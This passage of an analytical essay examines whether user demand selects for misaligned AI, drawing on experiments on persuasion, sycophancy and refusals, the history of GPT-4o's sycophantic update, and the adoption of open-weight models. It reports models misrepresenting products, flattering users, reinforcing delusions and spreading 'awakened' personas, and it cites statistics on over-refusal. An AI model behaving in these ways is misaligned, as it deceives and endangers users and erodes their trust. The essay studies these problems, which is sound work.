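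For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs gains and harms that come from different models or training methods. The 6.3% increase in sales is from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from Llama after text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9-point gain after text feedback with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language after rejection fine-tuning. Llama's own increases after text feedback were 26.2% and 8.5%. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback.

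The evidence for the 14% rise is also weak, because most of the rise comes from one low result before training. El and Zou ran each measurement three times. Untrained Llama misrepresented the product in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of its pitches, and the trained version did so in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%.

The evidence that Qwen's social media disinformation increased is much stronger. Its rate was between 1.56% and 1.76% in every run before training and between 4.69% and 4.89% in every run after text feedback. On the same task, however, Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular. Even after Qwen's rate nearly tripled, it invented figures less often than Llama.

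El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Harm increased in 13 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, compared with 18 when the audience was described by biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harms therefore depended heavily on which audience was choosing, although training made the texts more popular with both.

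Deception can explain only part of the extra sales. The trained Llama model misrepresented products in 2.6% of its pitches, and its win rate was 5.9 percentage points above chance. Even if every misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, more than half of the gain would have come from pitches that passed the check. A seller could probably have discarded the misleading pitches and kept most of the extra sales. This evidence suggests that misrepresentation was more a by-product of training for persuasion than the reason customers bought.

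El and Zou tested the sales result on people. In 925 choices between product descriptions, 38 participants preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated customers' taste in sales pitches resembled that of real ones. But El and Zou did not examine whether people preferred the misleading pitches, and participants did not receive the products, so they could not check the descriptions against them.

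### Whether people prefer a chatbot that takes their side

Experiments on sycophancy involve people more directly. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

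They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

| Change when the reply approved | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
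|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the approving replies about 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher if it had approved. Telling people that a reply came from an AI reduced their trust in the reply, but it still influenced them as much as one they thought a person had written.

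Approval therefore made the chatbot more attractive and its advice worse. This matches the adoption claim more closely than anything in the arithmetic market, because people liked the harmful trait itself. Many also failed to recognise it. Participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, says that the researchers told one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Condemning everyone is no more honest than approving of everyone. The live chat therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that people prefer approval to condemnation, but it doesn't show how they would rate a chatbot that weighed both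 sides.

The imagined conflicts come closer to testing honesty, because the disapproving reply matched what human readers had concluded. People preferred the approving reply there too, but they were judging advice about someone else's conflict. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition in their experiments, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval.

These experiments also relied on people's own predictions of whether they would return, and did not track whether they did. A person who enjoys being told they were right in a conflict may think differently a few days later, if the other person is still not speaking to them. AI companies can observe whether users return, as OpenAI did when it tested versions of GPT-4o on its users.

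### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, has collected a much larger record of people's preferences. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. When developers use the resulting ranking to choose a model, the votes affect which model is used by people who never voted.

The ranking cannot simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating *R* and assumes that

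chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that best fit all the votes. Only the differences between ratings matter. Two models with equal ratings each win half their contests, a lead of 100 points means winning 64%, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the ratings imply that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared.

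A single rating averages over every kind of prompt, so it cannot show whether a model lost votes for giving poor answers or for declining to answer. To separate these causes, Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to nearly 50,000 Arena contests.

| Type of answer | Win rate against all answers | Win rate against normal answers |
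|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win less than 50% of the time because many votes are ties. Voters disliked being told that a model could not help, and disliked even more being told that it would not.

How much refusals lower a model's ranking depends on how often it refuses. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one refuses some prompts that the other answers. If, excluding ties, the refusing model wins 5% of the votes on those prompts and half of the votes on all other prompts, the formula gives the following ratings.

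| Prompts refused | Votes won overall | Rating compared with the other model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | −3 |
| 5% | 47.8% | −16 |
| 10% | 45.5% | −31 |
| 20% | 41.0% | −63 |

A model that refuses only the most dangerous 1% of requests would lose little ground to an equally capable rival, while one that refuses 10% of requests would fall well behind. Developers could therefore avoid most of the penalty if they can limit refusals to requests that really are dangerous.

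Refusing is also not always the aligned response. A model that won't help a novelist write a murder scene is failing its user, and voters are right to mark it down. Pasch found that voters were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. Voters are therefore partly penalising bad judgement, and the overall figure of 8% does not separate this from dislike of justified refusals.

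Pasch's follow-up paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than people did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A developer who tests a cautious model on a simulated audience like El and Zou's could therefore underestimate how many real customers it will annoy.

### What refusals cost outside the Arena

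Voting between two free answers differs from leaving a product. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect whether people continue a conversation, using records of conversations with 15 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024 or built on models from that time.

Kireyev compared conversations where the model refused the first prompt with conversations where it answered, and checked whether the user sent another message after that first reply. The conversations he compared began with nearly identical prompts and had similar riskiness scores. This was possible because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Without this matching, the comparison would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies.

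Adjusting for the prompts made a large difference in some cases. Users of the open chatbot Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev accounted for the prompts, the gap fell to 3 points and was not statistically significant. Pasch's figures are not adjusted for prompts, so they may overstate how much of the penalty comes from the refusal itself.

Kireyev could precisely estimate the effect of a refusal in 13 cases, each pairing one model with one group of conversations. In 7 of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. He found no clear effect in the other 6. The reduction shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17 points in March 2023 to 13 that November and 10 in January 2024.

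The number of users a model loses because of safety also depends on who is using it, so no single figure applies in general. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in ordinary traffic and 2.9 in a sample with many more risky prompts.

In a group of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, although the estimate was too uncertain to rely on. Kireyev found that 78% of the follow-up messages containing text repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that measured only activity could mistake people trying to get around its safeguards for loyal users.

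His method assumes that refusal is the only difference between the refused prompts and their near-duplicates, and it looks only at the next message, not at whether someone cancels a subscription. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research websites. Even so, the effects are much smaller than the Arena results might suggest, and in nearly half the cases he could not distinguish them from zero.

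Developers can make refusals less unpopular by changing how the model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a study in which 480 people judged answers to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The type of answer strongly influenced whether people thought the model had behaved ethically, while the intent behind the request had almost no influence. If users judge a safeguard by whether they got an answer, their approval is a poor measure of whether it was needed.

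Refusals may also affect companies' market shares. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to model suppliers' market shares. They found that the leading companies' proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. Requiring every supplier to follow the same refusal policy would stop competitors from gaining users by refusing less, but it could also concentrate the market further among the companies that already lead.

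### Buyers who learn, complain and sue

None of these experiments tests whether customers buy again after a bad answer has harmed them. El and Zou's shoppers never used the product, Arena voters judge an answer before relying on it, and Cheng and colleagues questioned people straight after the chat. These designs measure first impressions well, but they are more informative about how a system attracts new customers than about whether those customers stay.

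Experience can change those impressions. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 144,000 Reddit posts and comments from the second half of 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas and found that it praised the ideas. Others had given the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and received criticism where ChatGPT had given praise, or had noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they rephrased a question. Many complained, or wrote instructions telling it to be more critical.

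But learning about sycophancy does not always make people want less of it. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation deliberately, and some said it helped them. The researchers found posts by searching for words related to flattery, so their sample was mostly people who had already noticed sycophancy. They could not tell how many users never notice it, or how many of those who complained later switched.

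Complaints and lawsuits act like the fines in the arithmetic market, and that experiment's figures give a rough estimate of how large they would have to be to favour accurate agents. Suppose agents pay for the tokens they write, plus a penalty of *F* tokens for each wrong answer. The average agent from the end of the market with fines writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, so a task costs it 443 + 0.06*F*. The average agent from the token market writes 160 tokens and is wrong 90% of the time, so a task costs it 160 + 0.90*F*. The accurate agent is cheaper only if *F* is above about 337 tokens.

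Refunding every wrong answer would impose a penalty of only 100, which is not enough. Compensating customers for the damage a wrong answer caused might be enough. If customers noticed only one mistake in ten, the penalty for each one noticed would have to be about 3,370, or nearly 34 times the price of an answer. Complaints may therefore fail to protect accuracy even when customers care about it. However, Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that charged for both tokens and errors, and a real one could produce agents unlike either of these two.

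The chance that someone notices a mistake varies widely between products. A customer who buys a silicone watch case can feel that it is plastic, return it and leave a bad review. A reader who sees the wrong death toll in a post will probably never check it. When a model answers a request it should have refused, the customer gets what they asked for, and the person harmed may never learn that an AI system was involved.

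## GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

In the experiments on sycophancy, people predicted whether they would return to a chatbot that had taken their side, whereas OpenAI could count how many real users returned. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, choosing a version that test users liked and came back to more often. It withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, partly because some users fought to keep it.

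Outsiders know about these decisions partly from OpenAI's statements and partly from employees who talked to reporters. The accounts agree on most of the order of events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about flattery.

### How OpenAI trained and chose the update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal,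 which had been limiting sycophancy.

The statement omits the weight given to each signal, but a made-up example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives approval a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change adds another fifth, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer moves ahead only when approval's weight exceeds one third, so neither change would be enough alone.

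The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested they liked the new version. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said that it felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their judgment alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

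For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, return rate had become an important measure at the company. Neither account gives the size of the difference.

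The employees also said that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had warned more specifically that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to praise users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI said in its statement that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy outside the formal test.

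Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove bad traits, and OpenAI had a written policy against sycophancy. But the company measured whether users came back and did not measure sycophancy before a launch, even though its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

### The rollback and the version it restored

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. ChatGPT told one user, who had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

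In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Praise that is pleasant in a single answer can become irritating when the model praises everything, and it loses much of its value once people compare answers and find that everyone gets the same compliments.

OpenAI described the restored version, known as GG, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. GG, released in late March, was better than its predecessor at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. It therefore kept the flattery that came with them, which makes sycophancy a correlated trait in this choice.

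GG had been ChatGPT's default for about a month without a comparable outcry. Complaints seem to have led to the removal of the version whose flattery was obvious enough to mock, leaving GG, whose flattery was easier to miss. GPT-4o remained the default for another three months.

### The reported harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

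These are the cases reporters could find, so the true number is probably higher. They don't give a rate or show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But they suggest HH was a small part of the problem. It was available for about four days, while some of these people were caught up in their conversations for weeks or months. Puzzling emails from enthralled users had also already reached OpenAI's leaders in March.

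OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. This estimate has the same limitation, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are unwell for other reasons. It also covers a period after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a safer default.

An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a company that judges a model by how often people return will count heavy use by some of its most vulnerable users as a success.

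Some OpenAI staff had seen this risk years before. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, had tested the company's technology in 2020 after people became attached to Replika, a companion app built on it. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Liebowitz and Margolis would need evidence like this to call an outcome an avoidable error, although her warning was about chatbots that keep people talking, not GPT-4o in particular.

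### Personas that users passed on

Some users also began to spread text that the chatbot had written. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and described a recurring pattern. A user would report that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a distinct persona, often preoccupied with spirals and its own consciousness. The user then posted the persona's writings and shared prompts called "seeds", which were meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", which recorded the details of one persona so that it could reappear later, sometimes on another company's model.

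The spread of these seed prompts is closer to evolution in the wild than anything in the chatbot market. The prompts meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but no company decides which ones get copied, so the domestication argument does not apply to them directly. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. This shows that seeds can work, though many other instructions to play a mystical character would probably produce a similar persona.

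The evidence that GPT-4o was especially prone to these personas is mixed. Lopez traced almost all the cases to ChatGPT and inferred the model version from circumstantial evidence. She also cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT's queries, so it would have appeared in most cases even if every model were equally prone.

The timing is more informative. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, and then a surge from the start of April. She blames the update of 27 March more than the one that OpenAI withdrew. On 10 April, ChatGPT began to remember past chats, too late to start the surge, though this may have helped sustain it. Still, people were copying these posts from one another, and posts that spread this way can surge without any change in the model.

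The Wall Street Journal independently found the same style. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, its reporters analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. These chats often mentioned spirals and sigils. They made up at most about one in a thousand of the conversations, and people choose which chats to publish, so the analysis confirms that the pattern existed but doesn't show how common it was among users.

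Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but she also found harmless cases and says psychosis was the exception. A commenter objected that the word explains little, because someone who believes a persona is sentient has an ordinary reason to help it, much as religious converts have a reason to spread their faith. Lopez replied that a willing host can still have a parasite. The commenter's point matters because predicting which prompts will spread requires knowing why people choose to share them.

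A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that a pattern of ideas is what gets copied, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could then be kind and sincere while the pattern behind it harmed people. By analogy with disease, the essay predicts that patterns which depend on a long private relationship will become milder, because they need a user who can keep chatting. Patterns that spread through public posts can do more damage and still get passed on. The essay also predicts that distinct strains will appear by late 2026, and it says that continued uniformity would be evidence against strong selection.

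Lopez saw the activity decline in August 2025, which she attributes to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. If she is right, the personas spread without anyone deliberately selecting them, but they still depended on a product that one company could switch off.

### GPT-5 and the protest

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and moved all ChatGPT users to it. The new model validated people less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

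Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost immediately. In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, three days after the launch, Altman had promised to bring the model back. He wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on in their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers.

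Users missed more than GPT-4o's flattery. Platformer reports that some had lost a working routine, and others suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and role-play. People who wanted its warmth or writing style had to accept its sycophancy too, so the protest doesn't show how many would have chosen the sycophancy on its own.

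The protesters faced a switching cost, because they had built habits and, in some cases, an emotional bond around one model.

### The "Code Orange" memo

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about it. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and, in the reporters' paraphrase, that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

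The memo suggests that the person in charge of ChatGPT thought the change of model had made it less appealing. Because this part is a paraphrase, it is unclear whether he himself linked the problem to safety. That month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that customers would soon be able to choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

The public figures don't show whether OpenAI lost users because of GPT-5. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in late April 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million by November, so it grew more slowly after the switch. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says ChatGPT missed a target of one billion by the end of the year. But growth may have slowed because ChatGPT already reached about a tenth of the world's population, which left fewer people to attract,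 and because rivals were improving. The same report says OpenAI missed sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business software, where a chatbot's warmth probably matters less. An A/B test like the one for HH could have separated the model's effect from other causes.

### Retirement and the 0.1%

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and most had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

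OpenAI officials gave a further reason in internal meetings, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, To Vima's reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. They said they had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. The public announcement did not mention this.

Estimates of how many people the 0.1% represented differ eightfold because OpenAI did not say whether it meant daily or weekly users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) used an estimate of daily users, while *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, a news report from the same month, used weekly users.

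| Basis of the estimate | Total users | 0.1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users, as estimated by Quiroz-Gutierrez | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Daily users, as given by Lopez in 2025 | 190 million | 190,000 |
| Weekly users, as used in the news report | 800 million | 800,000 |

The lowest figure is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day in 2025. If OpenAI meant daily users, the number was more likely 200,000 or above. The Journal's phrase was "hundreds of thousands", which fits whether or not OpenAI meant daily users.

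The 0.1% figure also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. Only customers paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. That is still a small minority, but people use a product less when it is harder to reach, even if they like it.

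More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Some used OpenAI's paid interface for developers, where GPT-4o was still available, to build their own versions of it.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a seller responsible for a defective product even if the seller was not careless. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

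Other families and users sued. On 30 January 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases into one proceeding, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. It was still at an early stage in August, when MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported the appointment of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs. Microsoft is also a defendant. Separately, a federal judge ruled in April that a case over a murder and suicide could go ahead alongside a related state case.

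Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that had earlier sued the companion service Character.AI, filed further private suits that month and expects them to join the San Francisco proceeding.

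If the plaintiffs win, damages would make harmful flattery expensive for OpenAI, but they would come long after it chose HH and could influence only later models. Lawsuits can also change a company's behaviour before any verdict, and OpenAI was facing several over GPT-4o when it retired the model. No public evidence shows how much those lawsuits influenced the decision.

### Demand or the default

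If user demand selected for flattery, more flattering versions should have gained users, and later models should have been flattering too. The A/B test fits this well, since users preferred HH and came back to it. OpenAI's decision to launch HH despite its staff's doubts also fits, as does the pressure to make GPT-5's successors warmer.

Other evidence fits badly with the idea that adoption favours systems that spread well over better aligned ones. HH's most vocal users rejected it within three days of its release to everyone. And when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to the news report of that month. OpenAI had therefore made later models warmer without making them as sycophantic as GPT-4o. Demand for warmth was strong enough to change the product, but OpenAI could meet it without as much flattery.

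The alternative reading is that OpenAI's control of the default decided the outcome. GPT-4o handled perhaps 65% of ChatGPT's queries when it was the default. Six months after it stopped being the default, 0.1% of users chose it each day. The first figure is a share of queries and the second a share of users, but that difference can't explain so large a gap, and users' tastes are unlikely to have changed so much so quickly. Most people used whichever model OpenAI gave them, as most Windows users had kept whichever firewall setting Microsoft chose.

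OpenAI's control of the default model explains how GPT-4o's share fell, but not why OpenAI used that control as it did. For most of 2025, it followed whatever user reactions it could see. It launched HH because test users liked it, withdrew HH when people mocked it, and brought GPT-4o back when subscribers protested. Users' preferences mattered even if they didn't choose a flattering model from a menu, because OpenAI was measuring those preferences and choosing for them.

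The retirement of GPT-4o is the best evidence that OpenAI could act against some of its customers' wishes. But the company had little to lose by then, since few people still used the model and newer ones offered some of its warmth. It would have been a harder test if a tenth of subscribers had still preferred GPT-4o.

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it had never released the model's weights. Lopez expects the personas to persist after GPT-4o is gone on open models, which no company can withdraw from people who have already downloaded them.

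## Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's weights private, but developers of open-weight models publish theirs, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Since the summer of 2025, Chinese companies have led in downloads of open-weight models. Most of the downloads are of Alibaba's Qwen family, and the start-up DeepSeek makes some of the most popular large models.

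In September 2025 a US government agency reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than American ones, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. These findings suggest that a less aligned product was gaining users, but its weak safeguards may not be the reason. The models were also cheap, capable and free to modify, which could explain the increase on its own.

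### The adoption loop

A company can train an open-weight model further on its own documents and run it on its own servers, so its customers' data never reaches the developer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models appealed to users because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, though not the best at everything. Alibaba and DeepSeek had restricted the use of some of their 2024 models, but in 2025 they released Qwen3 and R1 under standard software licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute them.

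Modified versions then attract more users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how TikTok's owner ByteDance turned a small Qwen model into one that captions videos. In late 2025 it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Anyone who needs captions can use ByteDance's version instead of training their own. By the end of that year, Hugging Face had over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. They make Qwen more useful to new users, much as a wide choice of software helped to sell personal computers.

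Luong calls this the first of two feedback loops. Adoption leads developers to improve and adapt the models, and the better models attract more adopters. Laboratories can build on one another's work without paying for the most expensive stage of training, smaller firms can adapt a model to a niche, and new companies can become known through a popular release. In the second loop, factories and robotics companies use the models, collect data from their operations and use it to make better models.

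The evidence for the first loop is good, but not all of its benefits go to the company that released the original model. A firm can keep its derivative private, and when DeepSeek trained a Qwen model to reason like R1, the result advertised DeepSeek as much as Alibaba. The second loop is mostly a forecast. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong whose cameras helped an AI system cut equipment repair rates by 20%, but this doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. Luong also cites a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered".

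A feedback loop of this kind could produce lock-in, but so far the leading model family has changed quickly. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models. Models from the French company Mistral were the basis for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta's Llama for 44% in August 2024, and Qwen for 69% in February 2026. Llama lost its lead despite its large installed base of derivatives. Its use fell further on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between hundreds of models. Among the ten leading open models there each month, Llama's share of use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Llama has lasted better as a starting point for new models, with about 10% of new derivatives over a year in which Meta released little.

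### Measuring adoption

Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, because a downloaded copy doesn't report back to its developer. Researchers rely on several partial measures.

| Measure | Result | What it fails to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face up to March 2026 | Chinese models 1.15 billion, US models 723 million | Whether anyone used the download, and how many customers one copy serves |
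| New derivatives on Hugging Face, February 2026 | 70% based on Chinese models | Derivatives that companies keep private |
| Tokens processed on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Chinese models in the top five places | Copies on private servers and models bought directly from their developers |
| Research papers that used a single model family | Qwen in 22%, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in 0.7% | Commercial and personal use |

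The first two rows come from Lambert and Brand, who argue in their wider project for more American investment in open models. The third comes from Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* and the last from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads, partly because automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly. A bank that downloads a large model once and runs it for a million customers may count as one download. Alibaba offers many small Qwen models, so download counts overstate Qwen's share of use. DeepSeek accounts for nearly half of all downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, the largest size class.

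OpenRouter measures use more directly, and its results differ. Its top five models in July 2026 came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, with none from Alibaba. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the second week of September, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion of the platform's 127 trillion tokens (48%) and American models processed 21.8 trillion (17%). Neither figure includes the remaining third, perhaps because the two totals cover only the leading models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the Chinese total for the week ending 22 November at 111 trillion of 210 trillion (53%). DeepSeek had held first and second place for five weeks.

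However, token counts are a poor guide to the number of users. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents' share of the tokens sent rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, and agents may re-read their own work dozens or hundreds of times. An agent that reads a 10,000-token record fifty times uses half a million tokens, perhaps on one small task, while a person asking a question might use a few hundred. A cheap model left running all night can therefore process more tokens than a more expensive one with many more users.

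Chinese companies lead in open-weight models on all four measures. These measures can't show whether those models have overtaken closed ones such as ChatGPT, because most ChatGPT users use it directly through OpenAI.

### CAISI's safety tests

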